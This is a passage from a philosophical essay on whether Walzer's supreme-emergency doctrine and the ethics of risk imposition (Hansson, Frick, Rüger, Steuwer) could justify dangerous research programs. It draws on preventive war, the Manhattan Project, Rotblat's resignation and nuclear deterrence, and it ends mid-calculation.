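This gives leaders much of what they would want from Walzer without making an exception to the rule. It also removes the duty of care that Frank Richards met by shouting into the cellar. Bellamy concedes that as many civilians might die under his proposal as under Walzer's, and that he cannot prove otherwise. He expects fewer deaths, because some of the most reckless bombing would stop and armies would be less likely to start a cycle of revenge attacks on cities. He adds that a rule without exceptions is stronger, which is true, but a rule that allows almost unlimited side effects still gives civilians little protection.

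Bellamy argues that a country close to defeat may relax precautions because it cannot spare soldiers and equipment. A laboratory in a race may be similarly short of time. But his proposal also requires an important target, and a research program meets that requirement less well. A commander has a fair idea of what destroying a tank depot will achieve, while a government can only guess what finishing a technology first will achieve, so it has less to weigh against the harm.

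Neu also counts foreseen killing as a supreme emergency, so he would say that even a proportionate program needs special permission. He takes no position on whether war can be justified at all. Parkin, a pacifist, reaches a similar view in *Pacifism, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Tragedy* (2014). He considers modern war itself the extreme measure, even if armies keep to its rules, because it kills so many innocent people. By the figures he cites, war killed about 87 million people in the twentieth century, 54 million of them civilians. He also denies that an option is justified merely because it is less terrible than the alternative.

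Neu has a point, because a family killed by a bomb aimed at the factory next door has lost as much as a family killed by a bomb aimed at their house. If he is right, a program that is certain to kill some people, perhaps by releasing a pollutant that causes cancer, needs the same kind of justification as bombing a city. His objection applies less well to a program whose main danger is an unlikely accident. Its managers foresee a chance of deaths, but if that chance is small enough, they can reasonably expect that nobody will die. If Neu extended his objection to foreseen risks, even driving to work would need a supreme emergency to justify it, since every drive carries a small risk of killing someone.

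### A right not to be put at risk

The ethics of risk is largely about how to object to serious risks without forbidding ordinary life. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson complains that moral philosophers have mostly left this problem to decision theory, which combines the values of outcomes with their probabilities. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one off the building without checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between these acts is not obviously a difference in probability.

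In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk no longer violates them. If any increase in risk were a violation, nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live, and society would be impossible. Nozick pointed out that ignoring risks below some limit, such as one in a million, does not suit a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights. If there is no minimum harm, it is hard to see what would justify a minimum probability. Requiring everyone's consent does not help either, because each of us could then veto everyone else's car and coal fire.

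Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and tries to work out when they may override it. He specifies that they override the right without cancelling it, which is also how Walzer thinks of the rights of the innocent in an emergency. He arrives at his rule in five steps, revising each version to deal with a problem in the one before:

1. We may expose a person to a risk only if a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets us sacrifice one person for the benefit of others.
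2. The greater benefit must go to the person at risk. This would end road traffic, because I gain nothing from a stranger's driving.
3. We may also impose a risk if several people share it and the person gains from the arrangement, as drivers do. This does not allow people to exchange different risks, such as the pollution from two factories whose products they use.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. But one class could then do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society.
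5. The system must also be equitable.

The last version could plausibly be the missing prohibition. It is easier to satisfy than noncombatant immunity, since everyday life routinely satisfies it. But where its conditions are not met, no benefit to other people can justify imposing the risk. Hansson calls this version preliminary and does not say whether a catastrophe could override it.

In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only person who can repair the leak has a 90 percent chance of dying if he tries. The alternative is to release the gas outside, where each of 10,000 neighbors would then have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means ten. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send him, to avoid treating him unfairly. Anyone who adds an emergency exception to Hansson's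 rule must therefore decide how many expected deaths outweigh unfairness to one person.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, tries to solve Nozick's puzzle by looking at the nature of risk. Smith argues that playing Russian roulette on another person violates that person's rights even if the gun does not fire. No amount of pleasure could justify it, and the victim or a bystander could use extreme force to stop it. Yet making toast also carries a tiny risk of killing a neighbor. Smith separates risk as probability from risk linked to normalcy, which depends roughly on whether the harm would depart from the normal course of events. This might distinguish a program in which disaster would require several independent safeguards to fail from one with the same odds of disaster in which, as with the revolver, disaster is one of the outcomes to be expected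 when everything works as usual. There is also disagreement about what a risk adds once somebody has died. *Risky Killing* (2017) argues that the risk still counts against the action, even when the action does violate someone's rights.

### Prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

Many recent writers on risk are contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is right if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death. It is less clear how strong a complaint someone has against a chance of death.

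Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. A complaint against a risk is then as strong as a complaint against the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. Other contractualists look at the harm that will result, or *ex post*, and give full weight to the complaint of whoever ends up suffering it. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference through one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

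- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can already identify.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, even though about a thousand children will die. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to each child and Vaccine 1 only 8, so a parent thinking of any one child would choose Vaccine 2. Frick rejects Vaccine 3 because the thousand identified children have full-strength complaints against it. On the ex post view, Vaccine 2 is almost as hard to justify as Vaccine 3, since we know that some child will die.

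Rüger objects that Frick gives too much importance to whether we know who the victim is. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of heavy glass. We can let him shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should spare her. If the boxes are painted so that we can't see inside, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view implies that we should let the person in the ordinary box die. Neither Rüger nor I can see why painting the boxes should make that difference.

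The objection matters for research programs because a government could make a program easier to justify by not finding out who is most vulnerable to it. Frick allows decision-makers to skip a test that would identify the victims if the test is too expensive. That is reasonable for a vaccine, but dangerous when officials would prefer not to know who the victims will be.

Frick also admits that his view goes too far when the numbers are large. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on safety improvements that would save, on average, two of a hundred other miners. With a thousand other miners, the improvements would save twenty on average, and he thinks that at some such number we should let the trapped miner die. He therefore adds a separate principle about people's well-being in general. Rüger calls this ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could use the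 same principle.

### Two ways to 300,000 expected deaths

Imagine two ways of averting the same danger. A bombing campaign is certain to kill 300,000 chosen civilians, roughly the number of Germans that the British bombing killed by Walzer's figures. A research program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill all 300 million people it endangers, and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability:

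- Bombing: 1 × 300,000 = 300,000
- Program: 0.001 × 300,000,000 = 300,000

Double effect treats the bombing and the program very differently. The deaths are the means by which the bombing does good, so only a supreme emergency could make it permissible, however much good it does. The program's managers do not aim at any deaths. If developing the technology is acceptable in itself, they have to show that the benefit is large enough and, on Walzer's version of the principle, that they have accepted some burden themselves to try to reduce the danger.

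Someone who minimizes expected deaths will be indifferent between the two. Hansson thinks this way of choosing works best for frequent events. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making them compulsory will save about a hundred people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. A single program gives chance no opportunity to even out. If governments ran a thousand independent programs like this one, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one accident, and the safe outcomes of other programs could not make up for 300 million deaths.

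It is therefore reasonable to be especially cautious about the largest disasters. Expected-value reasoning does not allow this if every death counts equally, but a planner who weighted each outcome by the square of the number of deaths would find the program a thousand times worse than the bombing. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would rightly object that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. But Walzer also values people's communities, and killing 300 million people could destroy whole nations, while killing 300,000 might destroy none. Double effect makes the bombing harder to justify, but the value Walzer places on communities is a reason to fear the program more.

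Hansson's rule forbids the bombing because its victims get nothing in return. The rule also forbids the program, unless the people at risk belong to a fair system that benefits them. The program's risk is also high by ordinary standards. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for an acceptable risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that it is hard to find any above one in 10,000. A 1-in-1,000 risk is ten times that last figure.

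On Frick's view, each of the 300,000 civilians has a full-strength complaint against the bombing, while each of the 300 million people has a complaint only a thousandth as strong against the program. On the scale from the vaccine example, the program's burden on each of them is 0.01 out of 10. If we compare only individual complaints, a government could run the program to spare one person a mild but permanent ailment. Frick would presumably avoid this result by appealing to his further principle about well-being, but then the total number of deaths decides the matter. The research organization Rethink Priorities draws a similar conclusion about extinction risk. On this view, nobody has a strong claim to help in preventing a global catastrophe, because each claim is discounted and the claims are not added together.

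The ex post view does not condemn the research program any more firmly than the ex ante view does, because the program has the same structure as a case Steuwer describes. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government can prevent the catastrophe in more than one way. Under one option, a man in Florida would lose his leg. Another is to release a gas that will travel to California, where it has a one in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing all 40 million Californians. Whoever turns out worst off has only a one in 40 million chance of dying, the same as everybody else. It makes no difference whether we consider people's prospects or the eventual victims, since either everyone dies or nobody does.

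The two views lead to different conclusions if we change the kind of harm. Suppose the program is certain to kill 300,000 of the 300 million people by slow contamination, and nobody can know which ones. Each person still faces a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the two programs are equivalent on Frick's view. On the ex post view, this program is much worse than the first, because 300,000 people will have full-strength complaints. An ex post contractualist who refuses to add up small complaints therefore has to be more lenient toward the first program, even though it could kill a thousand times as many people.

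Steuwer thinks that contractualists who want to condemn the gas by adding up tiny complaints face a problem. In Scanlon's well-known example, a worker in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If millions of tiny complaints could outweigh one serious complaint, we might have to leave him there until the match is over. Steuwer does let complaints add up when they are strong enough to be relevant to the complaints they compete with. In a technology race, the people whom the program protects also have discounted claims, because the rival may never attack and the program may not stop it if it does. If the claims on both sides are similarly strong, contractualists can add them up, and the result will look much like ordinary proportionality.

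### When proportionality is the stricter test

A program can fail the ordinary proportionality test and still appear to qualify for an emergency exemption, so a government might sometimes prefer the exemption even though it applies only in extreme cases. Imagine a country of 20 million people with a 50 percent chance of being exterminated by a rival. A research program would reduce that chance to 49 percent, and nothing else would reduce it at all. The program would save 200,000 lives on average but cause 300,000 deaths, so it is disproportionate. It would have to reduce the danger by 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it took.

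The government could still argue that it faces a supreme emergency, because the danger is as horrifying as any, the rival is about to strike, and only the program offers any hope. Walzer sets no minimum odds for his wager. His ban on causing a worse disaster would certainly cover 300 million deaths, but the accident has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening, and he does not explain how to apply the ban to a disaster that is only possible. His requirement of proportionality does not settle the matter either. If a community's survival is worth more than the lives of its members, a government can claim that saving an average of 200,000 of its own people justifies causing an average of 300,000 deaths. Primoratz would reject the program, because a one-point improvement is not a strong reason to believe that it will work.

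The program would be tempting because it makes every citizen safer. It adds a 1-in-1,000 risk from the accident for each of them but cuts the risk from the rival by 10 in 1,000. The program is disproportionate only because it also endangers at least 280 million people who live elsewhere and whom the rival does not threaten.

If the program reduced the danger by three points instead of one, it would save 600,000 lives on average, twice as many as it would take. It would then pass the test of proportionality without any appeal to an emergency. But the 280 million outsiders would still gain nothing, so Hansson's rule would forbid it. A special permission could make a difference here by allowing a community to override outsiders' right not to be put at risk for someone else's benefit, as long as the program did more good than harm overall. Defenders of this permission would still have to say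 how grave the danger must be before the right can be overridden, and how much risk the outsiders must bear.

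## Imminent danger when the response takes years to build

Walzer's doctrine applies only when the danger is imminent. That condition suits a decision to use bombers that already exist, such as Churchill's in 1940, when he could order a raid and have planes over Germany within hours. A research program may take five or ten years to produce anything useful, so a government that waits until the danger is imminent to start one could have nothing ready in time.

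### The last chance to act

Suppose a captor plans to kill his prisoner on Friday and will leave him unguarded only on Monday. If the prisoner can escape only by force, he has to use it on Monday, when nobody is about to hurt him. Few people would tell him to wait. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, raises the same problem for criminal law, asking why an attack must also be imminent if force is necessary to stop it. The imminence requirement makes a difference only when it rules out the one defense people have, and Allhoff would drop it.

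The argument extends easily to research. If a danger will arrive at time *T* and the only effective response takes *L* years to build, work must begin by *T* − *L*. A country that expects a rival to have a decisive weapon in 2040 and needs eight years to build a response must start by 2032. The lead-time argument keeps one of Bellamy's two requirements for imminence, that leaders have no alternative, but drops the other, that the danger be present.

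The argument succeeds for the prisoner because he knows who is going to kill him, when, and that he has no other way out. A government looking eight years ahead knows none of this. It can only estimate *T* as a range. If the rival might finish at any time between eight and twenty years from now, a government that wants to be safe has to start today, probably years too soon. A longer *L* also makes the evidence worse, because the government has to predict further ahead, and in the meantime the rival's project may fail, or its leaders may change their minds or lose power. An imminent danger gives leaders good evidence that the threat is real and that alternatives have run out, so when the danger is not imminent, they need that evidence from another source.

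### Preventive war and the last window

International lawyers have a similar dispute about when a state may strike first. Schmitt (2003) explains in *Preemptive Strategies* that force used in self-defense must meet the criteria of necessity, proportionality and imminency, which come from the nineteenth-century *Caroline* case. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in that case that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

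Schmitt thinks it would be absurd to make a state wait until it is attacked. He would let it strike first, in the last possible window of opportunity, if an attack is almost certain. A post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), quotes the three elements of his test: the enemy must be able to attack, it must have decided to attack, and the victim must need to act now or lose the chance to defend itself effectively.

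In chapter 5 of his book, Walzer places first strikes on a spectrum from Webster's standard, which permits little more than a reflexive defense at the last minute, to preventive war, which responds to a distant danger. Defenders of preventive war classically argued that a state should fight before the balance of power tips against it, because waiting would mean a larger war at worse odds. This is very close to the lead-time argument. Walzer rejects it because power is always shifting, so the rule would lead to endless wars and the deaths of soldiers who were doing nothing threatening.

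Walzer draws the line between the two ends, at what he calls "sufficient threat". A state may strike first if its enemy shows a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that if war came the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer thinks Israel was entitled to strike first, as it did on June 5.

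Walzer lets a state act before an attack is imminent if its ability to defend itself is running out. But he requires open hostility first, and Israel had only weeks to act. A rival in a technology race may have neither the weapon nor any plan to use it. Walzer also says that military preparations in an ordinary arms race are not a threat unless they break an agreed limit.

Building a weapon is not attacking anyone, as a defender of the program can point out, and Walzer himself mentions arming and waiting as an alternative to striking first. Ordinary rearmament needs no special permission. But this program needs permission to override the rights of people who are not part of the conflict, and it would be strange if a government could get that more easily than permission to fire on a hostile army.

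The last-window test is also easy to stretch. In 2022 Schmitt treated all three elements as essential when he rejected Russia's claim that it had invaded Ukraine in self-defense. After Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, he extended the first element to cover a capability that Iran was likely to acquire in the near term. He reasoned that Iran could assemble a weapon quickly and in secret, then store it underground. As Opinio Juris points out, this leaves unclear whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. By its count, at most four states have claimed a right to act in the last window, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement oppose any widening of self-defense. The count matters only for the law, but the vagueness is just as serious a problem in ethics, where the near term might have to last a decade to cover a research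 program.

A decade also leaves time to try other things. In a preface written after the invasion of Iraq, Walzer accepts preventive force short of war, including embargoes, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. He rejects the argument that a quick war would have done less harm than containing Iraq for years, because that argument relied on an optimistic estimate of the war's harm. He says leaders are not morally allowed that kind of optimism, given the risks they are imposing on other people. The same restriction should apply to the sponsors of a dangerous technology program.

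### Belgium and better odds

On August 4, 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this broke international law and wronged the Belgians, and promised to make amends after the war. But he said Germany was in a state of necessity, and "necessity knows no law". He claimed that France was ready to invade too, but that "France could wait, we could not."

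That last remark is a last-window argument. Walzer takes the speech seriously, because the chancellor did not pretend that the Belgians had done anything to lose their rights. He finds claims of necessity at two levels in it:

1. **Strategic:** Germany had to attack Belgium in order to avoid defeat.
2. **Moral:** Germany had to avoid defeat, because it was fighting for what the chancellor called its "highest possession".

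Both claims would have to be true to justify the invasion, and Walzer thinks both were false. The German General Staff had long seen Belgium as the most expedient route to a quick victory over France, before Germany was fully engaged with Russia, but it was not the only way to defend Germany. The chancellor feared a French attack on the army's flank, but the French could outflank the Germans only if the Germans had mobilized farther north for the invasion. Going through Belgium offered a better chance of winning and fewer German deaths. Walzer rejects the moral claim because neither Germany's independence nor the lives of its people were at stake. He suggests that the war was really about things like Alsace-Lorraine and colonies in Africa.

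The chancellor wanted to override Belgium's rights at the first minute instead of the last. Walzer makes the same complaint about Britain's mining of Norwegian waters in 1940, although in that case he accepts that defeating the enemy was morally necessary. Even against the Nazis, he says, a country may not reduce its own risks at the expense of innocent people.

Yet reducing risk is usually all that a research program can do. Imagine a government that makes the following estimates:

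- There is a 40 percent chance that the rival will build the weapon.
- If it does, and nothing stops it, there is a 25 percent chance that it will use the weapon to destroy the country.
- There is a 50 percent chance that the government's own program will finish in time.
- If it does, there is a 40 percent chance that it will stop a rival that would otherwise attack.

Without the program, the chance of destruction is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent. The program cuts that chance by a fifth (0.50 × 0.40), to 8 percent. It therefore saves the country in only two cases out of a hundred. In ninety the country survives with or without the program, and in eight it is destroyed despite the program.

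Reducing the risk of national destruction by two percentage points is a large benefit, and the government can count it when judging whether the program is proportionate. But the government cannot honestly say that the country will perish without the program.

Walzer's example makes this distinction less sharp than he suggests, because his wager in 1940 was also about odds. It differs from Belgium partly in degree. In Walzer's version of 1940, a single measure would raise the chance of survival from very poor to fair, and no other measure could. A research program could meet that standard if it raised a country's chances from poor to good and had no substitute. The program in the example falls far short. Walzer sets no minimum odds, so anyone who wants to use his doctrine in peacetime has to supply a threshold.

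### Too early and too late

Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, considers supreme emergency as a reason for acquiring nuclear weapons and sees two ways to misuse it. A government may invoke it too early, starting a weapons program just in case, well before any emergency exists, because waiting would mean racing to obtain nuclear material, build the weapons and find a way to deliver them. It may also keep the weapons after the danger has passed, as the United States has done since the fall of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

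Long lead times contribute to both problems. They give a government a reason to start before it has good evidence and a reason not to stop, because if the danger returned, it would need years to rebuild what it had given up.

Bass anticipates the objection that his strict standard would keep a state from starting work until an emergency was looming. He replies that waiting would be easier for a country like Japan, which already has a substantial operation for producing nuclear material. He adds that states often start for much weaker reasons. India began secretly building its nuclear infrastructure in 1948, soon after independence, and Bass takes this as evidence that a restrictive standard is needed.

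This does not quite answer the complaint, because even if some states start too soon, others may not be able to wait safely. Japan's example is more helpful because it suggests that a government can shorten *L*. It can train specialists, build ordinary facilities and do the safer research in advance, and leave the dangerous steps until it has better evidence. This carries its own risk, since a rival may see a country that could build a weapon within a year as nearly as threatening as one that already has it. But the lead-time argument applies only to work that cannot wait, and a government should have to show which parts of its program meet that condition.

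### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical test of these ideas. It was a wartime program, but the fear behind it began before the war. In a letter dated August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Walzer stresses that the scientists sought out this work. Many were refugees from Europe who knew what a Nazi victory would mean.

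The fear was reasonable, since the German army took charge of a group of uranium researchers as soon as war broke out. But in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude that Germany never started a bomb program. Using the costs and timetable of the American project, they estimate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun an aggressive program by about mid-1940. German physicists never properly worked out how a bomb would function, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Britain in a few days.

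| Date | Germany | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | | Frisch and Peierls explain how a uranium bomb could work |
| Mid-1940 | Last realistic date to start a program that could deliver bombs in 1944 | |
| Early 1942 | The army withdraws from uranium research | |
| June 1942 | Albert Speer, the munitions minister, decides an atomic bomb is futile | |
| August 1942 | | The Manhattan Project formally begins |
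| November 1944 | | Investigators conclude that Germany has no bomb |
| July 1945 | | First test of an atomic bomb |

The United States took about three years from the formal start of the project to produce its first four bombs. To answer German bombs that might arrive in mid-1944, officials would have needed to start in mid-1941. By that measure the project began a year late, although the danger it was responding to did not exist.

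On a strict reading of imminence, the Manhattan Project never qualified as a response to a supreme emergency. By Walzer's dating, Britain's emergency was already ending when the project formally began. Yet he also says that the atomic scientists' "own supreme emergency" ended with the discovery in November 1944 that German scientists had made little progress toward a bomb. This implies that the atomic scientists had been in one until then. He seems to count a reasonable fear of a hidden program as an emergency, but he does not explain how this fits his requirement that the danger be close.

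The last-window reading suits 1942 better. The United States was at war with a government that had conquered much of Europe, so its hostility was clear and only its capability was in doubt. A government in peacetime has to guess both whether a rival is hostile and what it is capable of.

Much of the early work on the atomic bomb did not need an emergency to justify it. Writing the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, for example, put nobody in danger. The serious hazards came later, with reactors, radioactive waste and a test that scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. By then, officials could have had better evidence about Germany's nuclear program.

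### What the Allies knew

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, American officials acted on the assumption that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry behind them, unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary. Preston (2017) likewise attributes the Allied effort to uncertainty combined with fear of the worst case. Schmitt's test is almost the reverse, since it requires a very high expectation of attack before a state acts.

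There were signs that the worst case was wrong. Peierls went through German scientific publications for the first few years of the war and saw no sign of a crash program. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote later. In August 1942, the month the Manhattan Project formally began, he and Klaus Fuchs reported that recent German papers relevant to the Allied work mostly dealt with minor matters. British intelligence may have known even more. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* (Lustig 2008) discusses the claim that the spy Paul Rosbaud reported Germany's decision to give up on a bomb, though the evidence for that claim is thin.

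Similar hints followed. On March 4, 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a newly published German paper. As Popp and colleagues explain, its open publication suggested that German scientists were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that it might be a deception. Two Italian physicists told American investigators that a German bomb would take at least a decade.

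None of this was proof, and a responsible official could not have ended the project because of a few journal articles. But Walzer requires leaders who make his wager to study the case as closely as they can, and the Americans were slow to do so. General George Marshall did not suggest a dedicated intelligence operation, which became the Alsos Mission, until the fall of 1943. Part of the problem was that secrecy kept the project's managers from telling military intelligence anything about atomic energy, so intelligence analysts could not have assessed Germany's progress. A secret peacetime program would face the same difficulty, because the people best placed to check whether the danger is real may not know the program exists.

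By the time Alsos had an answer, the United States had built most of what it needed. The project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the first large plutonium reactor had started running that September. Popp and colleagues say the program's cost and complexity had by then given it so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." But the scientists no longer controlled the project, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which Walzer thinks had never posed a comparable threat.

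### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, had joined the Manhattan Project because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. According to Rotblat's *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner with him in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany.

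Rotblat stayed on the project at first, though he already expected the war in Europe to end before the bomb was ready, because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). He resigned when he learned, toward the end of 1944, that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat held himself to a stricter rule than the government held itself to. He thought the German threat justified his work, so he stopped when the threat disappeared. Most of his colleagues stayed. Some told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content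 to let others decide how to use it.

These are one man's recollections, published four decades later, and Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the story is more complicated than the usual version. Still, they show how little a change in the evidence may matter once a program is under way. The lead-time argument is for starting a program, so a government that relies on it should say in advance what evidence would make it stop and let someone outside the program judge whether that evidence has arrived.

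Rotblat could not play that role. Security officers at Los Alamos had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. The chief of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

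## Nuclear weapons in peacetime as the first extension

The United States kept its atomic bombs after 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. For the next four decades each country tried to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to answer it in kind. Walzer discusses this policy, nuclear deterrence, in chapter 17 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, right after his discussion of the bombing of Hiroshima. He concludes that deterrence is immoral but that governments may practice it anyway, because the bomb has put them in a supreme emergency. Walzer himself therefore extended his doctrine to peacetime, and anyone who wants to extend it further can cite him as a precedent.

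### Why the threat is immoral

Cold War deterrence rested on a threat to destroy the enemy's cities. A government that carried out the threat would deliberately kill millions of innocent people. It is harder to explain why the threat alone is wrong, since nobody is killed if it works.

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car to prevent road deaths. This would be no way to regulate traffic, even if nobody died. Walzer thinks the comparison fails because the babies would be traumatized, whereas the civilians whom deterrence threatens lead normal lives and hardly notice it. Deterrence does not injure or confine them, so in his view it does not directly violate their rights.

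Walzer prefers to compare nuclear deterrence to a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. The police might hate this policy and never have to carry it out, but they would still be committed to murder. He argues that a government that trains thousands of people to destroy cities on command is committed to murder too. Letting a computer retaliate automatically would not change this, because the people who designed and ordered the system would have intended the killing.

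Ramsey hoped to keep deterrence without this commitment. He would aim only at military targets and rely on the enemy's fear of the huge civilian deaths that would follow as a side effect. If that was not enough, the enemy would still worry that a country with nuclear weapons might use them on cities, whatever it said. As a last step, the government could deliberately appear willing to do so. Walzer answers that when a strategy depends on civilian deaths, calling them a side effect makes little moral difference. He adds that having a bomb is unlike having a rifle, which a soldier can use without harming the innocent, because a country keeps the bomb to make the threat. Walzer also doubts that a nuclear war could stay limited. Once a bomb aimed at a base has destroyed the city around it, the other side has to aim at a city to keep its own threats credible.

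### Why Walzer accepts it anyway

Walzer's defense of deterrence has six steps:

1. A nuclear-armed enemy poses two dangers. It could destroy a country, or it could dominate the country by threatening to destroy it.
2. The country could avoid destruction by surrendering, but it would then lose values central to its existence as an independent nation.
3. It cannot defend itself by ordinary means. In a conventional war, a side that keeps the rules may suffer a disadvantage, but it can usually find some way to compensate. Against an enemy willing to use the bomb, the disadvantage is absolute.
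4. Mutual disarmament would be better, but it takes two countries, while either can adopt deterrence alone.
5. A country acting by itself therefore has only one protection, which is to threaten to respond in kind.
6. A nuclear attack would be so terrible that threatening one in order to prevent it seems, in comparison, morally defensible.

The fourth step is the most important for peacetime programs. Walzer denied that American officials faced an emergency in 1945, because they could have removed the danger by changing their own aims. In a nuclear standoff, the two sides could remove the danger together but neither can alone, and he treats this as enough for necessity. A government in a technology race could make the same claim.

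Walzer attaches a duty to this permission. Governments must look for other ways to keep the peace and take every opportunity to escape from deterrence, even when doing so is risky. A government that relied on his argument but ignored this duty would be applying only part of it.

### An emergency without an end

Walzer writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". This is odd, since he allowed Britain only about two years of emergency. He thinks the nuclear danger is imminent because an attack could come at any time, but such an attack is not necessarily about to happen. Churchill had reason in 1940 to expect defeat unless he did something, while an American president in 1975 had no such reason to expect a Soviet attack that year. If imminence only means that an enemy could attack at short notice, every country within range of a hostile nuclear power is in an emergency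 for as long as the weapons exist.

Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, finds two positions in Walzer's chapter. In one, Walzer settles for coping with a supposedly permanent emergency. In the other, he urges governments to take risks to change what is necessary. Shue sides with the second.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Over forty years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. Ending the standoff permanently at a one-time 5 percent risk of war would be much safer over the same period, even though the risk that year would be five times higher than usual. Leaders who compare only the current year's risks will never take that step, so the emergency will continue.

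### How much a country must stand to lose

In chapter 17 Walzer sets a lower threshold for nuclear deterrence than for bombing cities, which he allowed only because of the special evil of Nazism. His case for deterrence requires only that a nation would lose the values central to its independence if it surrendered. It does not depend on Stalinism being a great evil, though he finds that highly plausible. In the lecture "Emergency ethics", however, he says that Americans accepted the risk of nuclear war to avoid "totalitarian" subjugation, not the ordinary kind. Bass reads the book's version as a milder sort of supreme emergency and the lecture as a return to graver claims.

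The two versions cover different countries. Under the book's version, the Soviet Union had as good a claim to a deterrent as the United States, and Walzer accepts that each new balance of terror is justified, or not, in the same way as the original one. The lecture's version gives a country a claim only if its rival is totalitarian, which the Soviet government could not plausibly have said of the United States.

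The lower threshold makes more sense given Walzer's first two steps. Nuclear destruction is horrifying enough to count as an emergency. The loss of independence explains only why a country may refuse to avoid destruction by giving in. A government that feared only domination by a rival with better technology could not rely on this argument, because it would not face destruction, the more serious of the two dangers.

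Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, doubts that even totalitarian rule is bad enough. The people of Warsaw were already living under what the West feared, and nobody believes that they wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb. Defenders of deterrence can reply that they are choosing a small risk of war over near-certain domination. Kenny gives their calculation in a simple form. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist rule, deterrence carries a 1 percent risk of war, and disarming alone makes communist rule virtually certain:

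- Deterrence: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- Disarmament: 1 × 1 = 1

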